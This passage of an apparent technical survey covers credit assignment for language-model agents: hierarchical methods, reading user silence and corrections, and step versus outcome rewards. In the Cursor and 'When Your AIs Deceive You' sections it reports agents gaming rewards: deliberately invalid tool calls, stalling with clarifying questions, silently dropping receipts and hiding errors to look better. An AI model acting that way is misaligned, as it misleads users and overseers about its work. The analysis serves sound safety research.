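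The relabeled record, however, contains no information about how "put every receipt in a table" would turn out with today's better worker. Liu (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, addresses this by estimating the value of the original subgoal under the current worker. On AntFall, where the robot has to push a block into a chasm and cross it, this raised success from 9.6% to 32.8%. Nachum and colleagues reported 66% for HIRO on their version of the task, so only the comparison within Liu's own runs is informative.

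Large agent systems face the same problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, a model that directs up to 100 subagents, in stages. It froze part of the system at first and trained the parts jointly afterward.

### ArCHer: messages and tokens

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), an early hierarchical method for language agents, has no subgoals. The upper level chooses a whole message, such as a search command, and the lower level chooses its tokens. Two models estimate $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ for whole messages, and every token in a message gets $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ as its advantage. An optional extra model subtracts a baseline for each token to reduce noise. ArCHer is unrelated to the 2018 ARCHER method for hindsight replay.

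In Twenty Questions, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 attempts to reach a score that took PPO more than 100,000. Part of this gain came from reusing old attempts, which PPO discards after each update, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy. Zhou and colleagues also show that estimating advantages token by token multiplies the worst-case error by $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum message length. For 64 tokens and $\gamma = 0.95$, that factor is 7.6.

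ArCHer treats a task of thousands of tokens as a sequence of 40 messages. But the misread dates still come 34 messages before the complaint, and the method does not distinguish a bad plan from bad execution.

### HiPER: subgoals in words

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the plan explicit. At every step, a single language model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then the current subgoal, then an action. The steps under one subgoal form a subtask. Training uses two value estimates, $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ for when the model is about to choose a new subgoal and $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$ for when it is acting under subgoal $o$.

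For an action, HiPER adds up the changes in estimated value from that step to the end of the subtask:

$$\hat A^{\text{low}}_t = \sum_{\ell=t}^{b_{k+1}-1} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell-t}\,\big[r_\ell + \gamma V^{\text{next}}_\ell - V^{\text{low}}(s_\ell, o_k)\big] .$$

Here $b_{k+1}$ is the first step of the next subtask. $V^{\text{next}}$ is the worker's estimate for the next state, except at the last step of the subtask, where it is $V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}})$. The worker therefore gets its signal at the end of the subtask, before the final result. For the choice of a subgoal, HiPER uses the same kind of sum but treats each subtask as one step:

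$$\hat A^{\text{high}}_{b_k} = \sum_{j \ge k} \Big(\prod_{i=k}^{j-1} \tilde\gamma_i\lambda\Big) \big[\tilde r_j + \tilde\gamma_j V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{j+1}}) - V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_j})\big] ,$$

where $\tilde r_j$ is the discounted reward earned in subtask $j$, and $\tilde\gamma_j$ is $\gamma$ raised to its length. The decision to keep or switch has its own advantage, which is positive for switching if $V^{\text{high}}(s_t)$ exceeds $V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o_{t-1})$.

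In the expense report, the chance of acceptance falls from 0.31 to 0.10 at step 6. With no discounting and accurate estimates, step 6 gets $-0.21$ and steps 7 and 8 get zero. Steps 1 to 5 get between $-0.16$ and $-0.20$ because they precede the fall, but this is noise that averages out over attempts. The manager's first subgoal also gets $-0.21$, although it was right, plus $0.95^4 \times (-0.10) = -0.08$ from the final rejection. HiPER therefore doesn't apply the charging rule within a single attempt, and relies on other attempts, in which the worker reads the dates correctly, to restore the manager's credit.

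HiPER can separate the manager's fault from the worker's in the case of the dropped receipts. The estimate $V^{\text{low}}$ takes the subgoal as input. When the subgoal is "put the readable receipts in a table", the estimate already reflects the omission, so the worker's advantage at step 22 is about zero. If the omission lowers the chance of acceptance, HiPER assigns the loss to the manager.

Both the prompt and the credit assignment contributed to HiPER's gains. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld's household tasks for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

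| Training | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO, which compares actions at repeated states | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

Writing down subgoals raised PPO's result by 13.1 points, and HiPER, also a PPO-style method, added another 14.0. With the 7B model, HiPER reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 83.3% on WebShop's shopping tasks, while PPO with its ordinary prompt reached 82.8% and 68.7%. Peng and colleagues also prove that HiPER's action advantages vary no more than those of a flat method if the value estimates are exact and $\lambda = 1$.

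### Hierarchy-of-groups: levels of shared history

In hierarchy-of-groups policy optimization (HGPO), a level has nothing to do with planning. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, address GiGPO's problem with matching observations that follow different histories. HGPO places each step in several groups. Group 0 contains all steps with the same current state, group 1 those that also share the previous state, and so on up to $K$ previous states. HGPO calculates an advantage in each group and combines them, with more weight on longer shared histories:

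$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k\, \frac{R - \mathrm{mean}(R_{G_k})}{\mathrm{std}(R_{G_k})}, \qquad w_k = \frac{k+1}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}(j+1)} .$$

Suppose eight attempts show the same table of receipts, and the user accepts four of them. Four of the eight also share the previous state, and the user accepts three of those. Three of the eight share the previous two states, and the user accepts two of those. A step from an accepted attempt that belongs to all three groups has advantages of $+1.00$, $+0.58$ and $+0.71$. Weighted by 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, these add up to $+0.71$. This is less than the $+1.00$ from GiGPO's comparison of current states, because attempts with the same history were already doing better than average.

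Comparing steps with longer shared histories is fairer but leaves fewer steps to compare. In WebShop, 90% of steps had the same current state as another step, but only 9% also had the same four previous states. Training only on steps with fully matching histories failed.

With the 1.5B model and $K = 4$, HGPO reached 94.9% on ALFWorld and 78.1% on WebShop, compared with 93.3% and 73.2% for GiGPO. GRPO, the flat baseline, reached 72.8% and 56.8%. With the 7B model, HGPO led GiGPO by an average of only 0.13 points. He, Feng and colleagues suggest that the larger model takes fewer redundant steps, which leaves less bias to correct. HGPO can improve the estimate for step 22, but it can't distinguish a fault in the subgoal from one in the action.

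### What the two levels may learn instead

A worker that earns reward for reaching subgoals can meet a subgoal as worded without doing what was intended. If the subgoal is "a table with no blank amounts", the worker can fill in the 12 missing amounts or delete the 12 rows. Le and colleagues had to close a similar loophole in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to fetch a key and then walk back. If it died after taking the key, it would reappear at the starting point and skip most of the walk, so they allowed only one life per attempt. This is evidence that such loopholes exist, but not of how often workers exploit them.

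HiPER avoids this incentive because both levels train on the result of the whole task, with no reward for completing a subgoal. But then nothing requires the worker to follow the subgoal. The agent could write "put every receipt in a table" as a subgoal and then leave some out, and a reviewer who read only the subgoals would find no fault with the plan. In the published examples the actions fit the subgoals, so this problem is still hypothetical.

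A manager can also choose subgoals that make credit easy to earn. If each completed subgoal earned a point, the manager would earn more points by making each receipt a separate subgoal than by setting the single subgoal "enter the receipts". HIRO and HiPER give no such points. Kimi K2.5's training includes extra rewards for parallel work and for finishing, with weights that change during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes a metric that distinguishes real parallel progress from padded activity. The metric suggests that padding is a practical concern, but it doesn't show that the trained model padded its work.

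There is better evidence that the division into subtasks can become meaningless. Nachum and colleagues report that option-critic, an earlier method that learns options from the task reward, often ends up with options that last one step or the whole attempt. HiPER subtracts some reward for every KEEP so that a single subgoal doesn't last the whole attempt. Without this penalty, success on ALFWorld fell from 95.3% to 76.6%, below the 81.3% that PPO reached with the same prompt. The best penalty was 0.3 per step, and success was worth 10, so keeping one subgoal for 40 steps would subtract 11.7, more than success adds. A penalty that strong also favors rewriting the subgoal for no reason. In practice, switching became more frequent early in training and then leveled off.

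The third risk is that training penalizes one level for the other's mistakes. Suppose the manager can ask the worker either for every receipt, with a list of the unreadable ones, or for only the readable receipts. The current worker often muddles the list, so users accept 40% of reports with the first subgoal and 60% with the second. With a competent worker, they would accept 90% with the first. Training on acceptance teaches the manager to choose the second subgoal, which is the right choice for the current worker. But the worker then gets no practice at making the list, so it doesn't improve enough to make the first subgoal the better choice.

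No experiment described here measured this effect with human corrections. The closest evidence is from Le and colleagues, who found that an agent without a reviewer for its subgoals learned much more slowly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They attribute this to bad subgoals filling the worker's training data with irrelevant experience.

More data of the same kind may not show which level is at fault, because the record can't show what an untried subgoal would have achieved. Zhang made the same point about single actions. A developer could restore the state before step 17 and run the current worker with each subgoal, then repeat both runs with a more capable worker. If the better subgoal helps only with the better worker, both levels need training. A simpler option is to show the user the third subgoal and ask whether it was the right instruction.

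## Interpreting what the person did not correct

If nobody asks the user whether "put the readable receipts in a table" was the right instruction, the developer has only the user's silence as evidence. The user complained about March but never mentioned the 12 dropped receipts. The user may have been happy to leave them out, but may also have skimmed the report, had no way to see that anything was missing, or noticed and decided it wasn't worth a message.

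### The probability that an uncorrected step was sound

How much silence reveals depends on three numbers: the probability $f$ that a step of this kind is faulty, the probability $s$ that the user sees the fault, and the probability $r$ that a user who sees it reports it. A faulty step escapes correction with probability $1 - sr$. If users never object to sound steps, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{no correction}) = \frac{1-f}{(1-f) + f\,(1-sr)} .$$

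Suppose a user accepts an expense report without comment. With made-up but plausible numbers, the silence has very different effects on three possible faults:

| Possible fault | $f$ | $s$ | $r$ | Chance the step was sound, before | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread dates | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 30% | 60% |
| Dropped receipts | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 70% | 71% |
| Untidy columns | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 70% | 72% |

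The agent drops receipts from 300 of 1,000 reports. The user notices 15 of these omissions and mentions 12. Of the 988 reports with no complaint about receipts, 288 are missing receipts. A developer who scores every uncorrected step as a success would reward all 288 omissions.

Many reports without a complaint aren't necessarily strong evidence that the agent is handling receipts correctly. If each report independently had a 4% chance of drawing a complaint, an agent that always drops receipts would have only a 1.7% chance of getting through 100 reports without one. But users have habits, so the reports aren't independent. If 5% of users always open the list of receipts and 95% never do, the chance of a complaint about a single report is still 4%. Yet about 95% of users will stay silent through all 100, so their silence on later reports adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

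In the running example the user did complain, and as the LOCI scores showed, that also counts against the agent's handling of the receipts.

Developers can estimate these numbers by having a second person check a sample of reports that drew no comment. Usage logs also help. If they show that the user never opened the list of receipts, $s$ is close to zero, and silence about the list should carry no weight.

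### People differ in what they leave unsaid

Some people speak up only when something is wrong, and others only when something is right. In 2014, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built a learning algorithm around this difference. In their model, a trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$, stays silent about an action that seems right with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent about one that seems wrong with probability $\mu^-$. This gives

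$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-, \qquad P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^- .$$

Silence can be evidence for or against an action, depending on how the trainer gives feedback. Suppose a trainer misjudges 20% of actions ($\varepsilon = 0.2$), and usually praises actions that seem good but ignores those that seem bad, withholding praise 10% of the time ($\mu^+ = 0.1$) and punishment 90% of the time ($\mu^- = 0.9$). This trainer stays silent after 26% of right actions and 74% of wrong ones, so silence is evidence that the action was wrong. If the trainer usually punishes bad actions and ignores good ones, with the values of $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ swapped, the percentages also swap and silence is evidence that the action was right.

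In a test of the idea, people taught an animated dog to chase rats. One version of the algorithm assumed that silence was equally likely after right and wrong actions, so it learned nothing from silence. It reached a fully correct policy in 23% of sessions, compared with 50% for a version that inferred each trainer's habits from the explicit feedback. The study was small, with 26 people who finished training at least one dog.

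Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 training sessions. Trainers mostly gave rewards in 125, gave both rewards and punishments in 93, and mostly punished in 6. Office users probably differ, because many of these participants were amateur dog trainers, who tend to teach with treats. The trainers also watched every action, so an algorithm can learn from these sessions how often a person lets a visible mistake pass, but not what the person would have said about receipts they never saw.

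*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced COACH, describes how trainers can also praise an agent less as it improves. A model of the trainer based on early sessions would then incorrectly classify later silence as disapproval.

Work on chatbots has used simpler rules. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) labels a chatbot's message good if the user replies, or if the reply has at least a set number of words. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), the model classifies the user's next message, and its instructions list moving on to the next stage as a sign of positive feedback. These rules can easily misjudge an agent's work. If the agent is scored on replies, a satisfied user who reads the report and closes the window would count against it, while a long complaint would count in its favor. If moving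 on counts as approval, a user who asks for a chart without having opened the receipts would be treated as approving the earlier work.

### Which features a correction covers

Even when a person corrects a step, they may not have meant to change every feature that the correction affects. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) with a robot arm carrying a cup. Someone who pushes the arm closer to the table may also tilt the cup by accident, and the robot has to infer whether the tilt was intended.

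The robot scores a path $\xi$ by its features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as distance from the table and the angle of the cup, with a weight for each. From the push, it estimates the path $\xi_h$ that the person had in mind, compares it with its own path $\xi_r$, and updates its weights $\hat\theta$:

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big] .$$

The all-at-once rule updates the weight of every feature that a person's push changed, including an accidental tilt. The one-at-a-time rule updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. Under both rules, a feature that the push didn't change keeps its old weight, so the robot infers nothing from the person leaving that feature uncorrected.

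In a simulation with a clumsy person, the robot that updated all its weights at once needed corrections at 5.24 time steps on average, and the robot that updated one at a time needed them at 3.56. Twelve people then taught a real arm. When both the distance and the cup angle were wrong, one-at-a-time learning ended with weights closer to the intended ones. When only the distance was wrong, one-at-a-time learning did better on the cup angle but worse on the distance. How long and how hard people pushed didn't differ significantly between the two rules.

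The same question arises with edits. Suppose the user replaces a March total of €1,204.37 with €1,650, changing both the amount and the rounding. Under the one-at-a-time rule, the agent would conclude that the amount was wrong and leave the number format alone, which is a sensible guess unless the user wanted whole euros.

Both rules assume that the robot knows about the feature the person cares about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, dropped this assumption. Their robot estimates how well its own model explains a push,

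$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\big)} ,$$

where $u_H$ is the person's push, $u_H^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and $k$ and $\lambda$ are constants. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, $\hat\beta$ is low, and the person was probably trying to change something the robot doesn't model. The robot multiplies its update by the probability that the push concerned a known feature. If that probability is zero, it learns nothing from the push.

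In one example, the robot could represent only preferences about the distance to the table, and a person turned the cup upright. A robot without this safeguard learned a false preference about the distance and began to oscillate, while a robot with it hardly changed its weights.

The safeguard fails when a feature the agent already represents happens to fit the human input. Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate paths that kept the cup away from their bodies. Some of these paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot, which had a feature for laptops but not for bodies, inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. Similarly, an agent that can represent date formats but not omitted receipts could attribute a low March total to the dates alone.

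### What the timing of a correction adds

People who are watching an agent choose when to step in, so the moment they choose also gives some information about the silence before it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested how much. In their data, 120 people supervised a robot arm that put shapes into holes of matching color, and made 3,585 corrections in 7,435 episodes. The researchers trained a model to predict the time $t_c$ of the first correction from the robot's planned path $\xi$ and a possible goal $g$. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns the prediction around:

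$$P(g \mid t_c, \xi) \propto P(t_c \mid g, \xi) .$$

If the arm has been moving away from the left-hand hole for several seconds and nobody has objected, that hole is probably not the goal.

Wang and colleagues combined the timing of a correction with where the person first grasped the arm and which way they began to move it. The combination estimated the goal better than timing or position alone when the researchers excluded corrections from the last 10% of the path, but worse than position alone when they included them. Many participants waited until near the end, when the arm's position already revealed the goal. Timing also didn't improve the estimate once the researchers knew where the person had let go.

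*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, November 2026) used 876 of these corrections to train models of what people value. One model was trained on the assumption that each moment before the correction was better than the next. Another was trained on the assumption that the corrected path was better than the planned one at each point. The model based on the corrected path identified the goal more accurately, with an error of 0.073 compared with 0.159. The model based on the moments before the correction was better at predicting when a person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds compared with 1.18. Training on both kinds of comparison gave strong results on both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

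These participants watched the robot continuously, but the expense agent's user saw nothing until step 40. The timing of "March is wrong" therefore reflects when the user opened the report and is not evidence that the first 39 steps looked fine.

### Three rules that fit "March is wrong"

Even if the developer finds the right step and the right feature, the agent can learn different rules from the correction. All of these would have helped to prevent the complaint:

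- Find out which date format the receipts use before reading them.
- Check the monthly totals against the receipts before finishing.
- Produce totals close to what the user expects.

The user would welcome an agent that checks dates and totals, but not one that aims for expected totals. If spending really doubled in March, the second agent would hide it. In an ordinary month, the correct total is close to the expected one, so the feedback doesn't distinguish checking the total from aiming for the expected one.

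An agent that learns the unwanted rule even though its training rewarded only accurate reports is an example of goal misgeneralization. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), this occurs when a model in a new situation keeps the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behavior fits a different goal. The definition doesn't require the model to represent or want that goal. In a well-known example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a video-game agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and skillfully reached the end of the level.

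*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the reward itself is wrong, and notes that both can happen together. Rewarding the absence of complaints is misspecification. Rewarding accuracy after a full audit would fix that, but the agent could still misgeneralize if every month in the training data were ordinary. The training data therefore need some months in which the correct total is surprising.

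### When the user sees only part of the work

A surprising total helps only if the person giving feedback can tell that it is correct. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed what happens when people judge an agent after seeing only part of what it did. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a trajectory $s$. The person sees only an observation $O(s)$, has a belief $B$ about what may have happened, and judges the average value under that belief:

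$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s') .$$

Ordinary training on this person's preferences maximizes $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

Suppose a complete expense report is worth 10 to the user, a report that lists its unreadable receipts is worth 6, and one that silently drops them is worth 2. The user can't tell a report that silently drops receipts from a complete one. If the user believes that 90% of reports without a list are complete, they will value such a report at $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2$. When some receipts are unreadable, training therefore favors dropping them silently (9.2) over listing them (6). Training would favor listing them only if the user believed that more than half of the reports without a list were incomplete.

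Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes the person overestimate its work more, on average, than the truly best policy would, and the person scores it higher. In their other type of failure, overjustification, the agent reduces how much the person underestimates its work but does worse work as a result. An expense agent might attach an annotated scan of every readable receipt to prove that the report is complete, leaving the user with 200 pages to go through. In the paper's examples, an agent that installs software hides error messages in one case and produces needlessly long logs in another.

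Training favors the policy that scores best with the person. If that policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't score best with the person, then the favored policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

A developer who knows what the person can see and believes could try to correct for it. In tests with simulated people and two small installation tasks, this produced the truly best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't determine what the person wanted. The expense report has the same ambiguity. From the user's judgments of reports without a list, the developer can infer only that the weighted average of complete and silently incomplete reports is 9.2. Values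 of 10 for complete reports and 2 for incomplete ones fit, but so do 9 and 11, since $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 11 = 9.2$, and with those values silently dropping receipts would be the best outcome.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for agents that answer questions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every robustly capable agent gives the answer the evaluator believes, whether or not it is true. A user who never notices missing receipts makes mistakes in a very simple pattern.

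A remedy therefore needs information that the user doesn't have. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a second model to read the agent's whole trajectory and point out deception, and penalized the agent when a verifier confirmed the claim. This method beat the strongest alternatives in tasks completed without deception, by 15.3% on a search task and by 39.8% on WebShop's shopping tasks.

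### Training on live reactions at Cursor

Cursor faces these problems on a large scale when it trains Composer on users' reactions. In 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version of the model.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and updates the model's weights.
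3. It runs the new version on test suites, including its own CursorBench, to check for regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts collecting reactions again.

The speed matters because it means the data come from almost the same model that Cursor is updating. Learning from real users also avoids the errors that simulated users introduce, although the signal is noisy and requires large batches.

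In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the model's edits persisted in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no baseline rates or margins of error. The first two measures also partly count silence as approval. Code that silently discards unreadable records can stay in a project for months without complaint if nobody notices.

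Cursor's Composer model learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to deliberately make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Part of the reward also depended on the edits the model wrote, and unwritten code received no penalty, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

In both cases, which data is missing depends on the agent's own behavior. Let $R$ be the reward an attempt deserves, and let $M$ be 1 if the system counts the attempt and 0 if not. Training maximizes $\mathbb{E}[MR]$ instead of $\mathbb{E}[R]$. If examples went missing at random, Cursor would only lose some data, but here the agent can choose an action that sets $M$ to 0.

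Suppose success earns $+1$ and failure $-1$, and the model has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. A genuine attempt earns $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average. The system discards invalid calls, so they count as 0 instead of $-1$, and the model does better by making one. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples worth $-1$, which makes a genuine attempt better whenever it has any chance of success. The hints in Composer 2.5 later gave Cursor a more targeted way to discourage invalid calls.

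Clarifying questions are harder to handle because they are sometimes the right choice. In this example, asking scores 0, which is better than editing whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of success, whether or not the answer would help. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward function kept this incentive from ever reversing, and that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the behavior, but they haven't published the new formula.

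One possible solution is to keep scoring the task until the model writes the edit, and to subtract a small penalty for the user's time. Suppose a successful edit scores 1, a failed edit scores $-1$, and each question carries a penalty of 0.3. An edit with a 40% chance of success then has an expected score of $-0.2$. If the request is ambiguous and the answer would raise the chance to 90%, asking first has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. If the request is clear and the task is simply hard, asking first has an expected score of $-0.2 - 0.3 = -0.5$, so the model should edit without asking. FACA's reaction labels instead reward questions that the user answers.

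Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, so that "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report". This is true of hacks that someone notices. Cursor's monitoring can detect a falling rate of edits, but an agent that silently drops receipts still produces reports that users accept. The Bayesian model above has the same weakness if a developer treats $s$ as fixed, because training can teach the agent to make its faults harder to see.

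They also expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents work for hours at a time, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. The expense report was also a complete outcome, but the user opened only the monthly totals.

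## Choosing between rewarding steps and rewarding results

Suppose a developer can pay for 400 human judgments. Reviewers could judge 400 finished expense reports, or each of the 40 steps in ten reports. Judging finished reports covers many more situations but doesn't show which steps caused a bad result. Judging steps identifies the bad ones, but if the agent drops receipts in 30% of its reports, ten reports will contain only about three examples of that mistake.

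### Two experiments with math problems

Researchers first compared rewarding steps with rewarding results in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a reasoning mistake. In one such solution, the model reached the correct answer of 12 face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

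| Training | How the final solution was chosen from 96 | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
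| Imitating human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step judgments | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows have almost the same share of wrong answers, although training on final answers needed only one to four human-written tokens per question and imitation needed hundreds. Imitation led to faulty reasoning less often, but the estimates are noisy. The rate of faulty reasoning was 7.9% to 31.7% for training on final answers and 4.8% to 18.0% for imitation, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake.

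Those two rows compare results with demonstrations. To label the model's own steps, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. As the last two rows show, the reward model trained on these labels did only slightly better than the one trained on final answers. Its training had also started from the other model's parameters. The model trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps anyway, since its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time.

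Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to math, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Expense reports are different, since users usually accept reports with missing receipts when nobody tells them about the omission.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) used models based on GPT-4 and harder problems. People labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The reward model trained on these labels scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. When it chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

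The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical data, in which the large step-trained model replaced human labelers. Training on step labels worked best at every dataset size. Training on final-answer labels worked worst, partly because these labels reward right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

This is good evidence that training a reward model on step judgments makes it better at judging solutions. But Lightman and colleagues didn't use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they graded the chosen solutions only on their final answers, so their experiment doesn't show that rewarding steps leads to sounder reasoning. Uesato and colleagues did measure reasoning after reinforcement learning. When training started from the imitation model, 3.8% of right answers had faulty reasoning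 with the step-trained reward model, compared with 3.4% with the one trained on final answers.

Annotators in both experiments looked only for the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues labeled every step from that mistake on as incorrect, which in the expense report would include the sound addition at step 15. Lightman and colleagues left the later steps unlabeled. Neither rule would record the dropped receipts at step 22 as a separate fault.

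Marking the first mistake also takes less work than you might expect from the choice between 400 reports and ten. When no program can check the answer, judging a whole solution already requires looking for a mistake, as Lightman and colleagues point out. A reviewer who audits an expense report can therefore mark the first mistake with little extra work, but a user who only glances at the totals can't.

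### Why results can be enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from results need not require much more data than learning from steps. They consider $n$ recorded attempts of $H$ steps each, all by the same old policy. The developer knows only each attempt's total reward $R$, and looks for step rewards that add up to it:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{\text{attempts}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2 .$$

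The true step rewards must be among the candidates $\mathcal{R}$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor, the estimated value $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ of any new policy $\pi$ is close to its true value $J(\pi)$:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{old}}(s,a)} .$$

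Here $d_h(s,a)$ is the probability that a policy reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. The number $C(\pi)$ measures how well the old data cover what the new policy does.

Suppose the state is just the step number, and the old policy flipped a coin between two actions at each of 40 steps. A new policy that always takes the first action takes it twice as often as the old one did, so $C = 2$. But the new policy is $2^{40}$ times, or about a trillion times, more likely to produce its full sequence of 40 actions than the old one was. Learning from totals had seemed to depend on this larger ratio, and the proof's main achievement is to replace it with $C$.

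The difficulty is that errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. For example, the fit might overrate an action at step 6 by 0.3 and underrate one at step 22 by 0.3. The total would be right for old attempts that contain both, but wrong for a new policy that takes only the first. The proof shows that good data coverage prevents this:

1. Take a state that the old policy visits often. If the state contains everything relevant to the future, what happened before it and what happens after it are independent. Later errors therefore can't reliably cancel earlier ones that vary from attempt to attempt. Since the totals are nearly right, the errors before this state must add up to nearly the same number each time, and so must the errors after it.
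2. States where this fails must be rare under the old policy. They can be at most $C$ times as common under the new one.
3. An attempt that avoids those states has almost fixed partial sums all the way through, so its total error is small too.

The result makes it possible to compare policies, but it doesn't guarantee that blame falls on the right step. If the fitted rewards are 0.3 too high for every action at step 6 and 0.3 too low for every action at step 22, all policies still get the right value. Under the bound, going from 10 to 40 steps with the same $C$ and the same guarantee also takes $4^3 = 64$ times as many attempts, though the bound may be pessimistic.

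### Why step judgments can still help in practice

A language-model agent's state usually includes everything it has seen so far, so its last state contains the whole attempt, and $C$ in the coin-flip example is again $2^{40}$. Jia and colleagues note this for models that choose one token at a time. With so little coverage, the bound is almost uninformative, and success depends on how well a reward model generalizes between similar histories. A direct judgment of step 6 is easier to learn from because it involves a history of only six steps, which has 64 possible versions in the example.

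The theorem also assumes that $R$ is the true total, but $R$ is wrong when a user overlooks the missing receipts. A reviewer who compares the table with the folder at step 22 would notice that receipts are missing.

Finally, the theorem concerns what the data could reveal to a suitable method. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of step supervision in practice comes from weaknesses in the methods that learn from results. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, tested this with models that write long documents. If a document's reward is the sum of its paragraphs' rewards, ordinary GRPO updates paragraph $t$ in proportion to

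$$r_t + \sum_{k \ne t} r_k ,$$

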